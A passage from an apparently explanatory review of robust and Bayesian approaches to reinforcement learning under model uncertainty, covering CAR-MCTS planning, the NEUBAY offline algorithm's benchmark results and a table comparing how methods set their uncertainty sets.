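This planner also scales much better than the earlier tree search. As the number of states grew from 100 to over a million, its time per decision stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds. The earlier search's time rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds, because its inner problem covers every state. On a Frozen Lake grid with a true slip probability of 0.05, CAR-MCTS with a depth of 11 kept nearly the maximum return for assumed slip probabilities up to 0.5. At 0.6 its return fell, because the radius had grown with the error and made the plan too cautious.

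The bounds cover only the error from searching too little. If the radius is too small, the planner can prove an action optimal for its set even though that action is wrong for the real system. Because the set is rectangular, it also allows slipperiness to change at every step, even if the ice is always the same.

### Averaging over models and adapting

The Bayesian alternative drops the worst case altogether. It gives every plausible model $m$ a probability based on the data $D$ and looks for the policy with the best average return:

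$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathbb{P}(m\mid D)}\left[R(\pi,m)\right].$$

This is the domain randomisation objective with a distribution learned from data, but the policy needs a memory to infer which model it is in. Suppose the machine's $p$ is either 0.05 or 0.15. The robust policy runs the machine slow, while the Bayesian policy runs it fast unless the probability that $p = 0.15$ is above 72%. If the factory has many machines, the policy can soon infer the right value from the first few breakdowns.

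*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues for a Bayesian approach with an example of two slot machines. In the recorded data, one machine pays out half the time, and there is no data on the other. A sufficiently cautious learner always plays the known machine and wins about 50 times in 100 plays. A Bayesian learner tries the unknown machine first. If it plays that machine 10 times and then keeps the better of the two, it wins about 90 times when the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time and about 46 times when it pays out 10% of the time, so it risks about 4 wins for a possible gain of about 40. The max-min policy never tries the unknown machine, because in its worst case that machine pays nothing.

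The NEUBAY algorithm trains 100 models on the recorded data and treats them as equally likely. Each simulated run uses one model throughout, and the policy learns to adapt to it. The risk is that training overestimates the returns from actions that the data don't cover. Other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty, but NEUBAY uses long simulated runs, which reduce the weight on the estimated value of the last state, where such errors build up. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate gets 95% of the weight after 5 steps and 8% after 256. A run ends only when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data.

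NEUBAY had mixed results on 33 standard datasets, mostly from simulated robots, with the highest score on 7. It averaged 80.1 on the 12 main locomotion datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best cautious method. On maze tasks it averaged only 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best of the other methods that learn a model. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets that came from poor policies or covered a moderate range of situations, but on only 3 of the 15 with decent but narrow data. On one of those 15, a hopper dataset, adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

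All these scores are average returns in the environment that produced the data, so they don't show how well NEUBAY would perform under changed physics or in a rare bad case. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by running policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. A designer who cannot do that would probably get worse results.

The half-cheetah results for SIRSA fit the Bayesian view, since the best version there maximised the average and adapted, while the peg results fit the robust view. An agent benefits most from adapting when it can learn about its environment easily and in time, and from caution when it can learn only by failing. Engelen and colleagues point out that exact Bayesian planning is intractable except in special cases, so practical methods depend on how well a limited collection of models represents the possibilities.

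### What each method still has to fix

The table shows when the designer must settle each part of the set. "Before" means before training.

| Method | What may vary | Family of sets | Distance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (SIRSA) | before, as a list of parameters | before | before, through the shape of the sets | starting width at deployment, then estimated |
| Ajay and colleagues | before, as a range of tasks | before | before | a list before, a choice from it at deployment |
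| Engelen and colleagues | before | before, as one full set | not needed | before, as the limits of the full set |
| Herremans and colleagues | predicted states, in a model learned in training | at deployment | at deployment | at deployment |
| Online robust planners | transition probabilities, around a nominal model | at deployment | at deployment | at deployment |
| Ni and colleagues (NEUBAY) | before, as a class of models | probabilities replace it | not needed | not needed |

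If an effect has no parameter in the simulator, like the bending legs mentioned earlier, SIRSA can only incorrectly fit it as a change in mass or friction. A planner that shifts predicted states can allow for the effect, but only if someone chooses a large enough radius.
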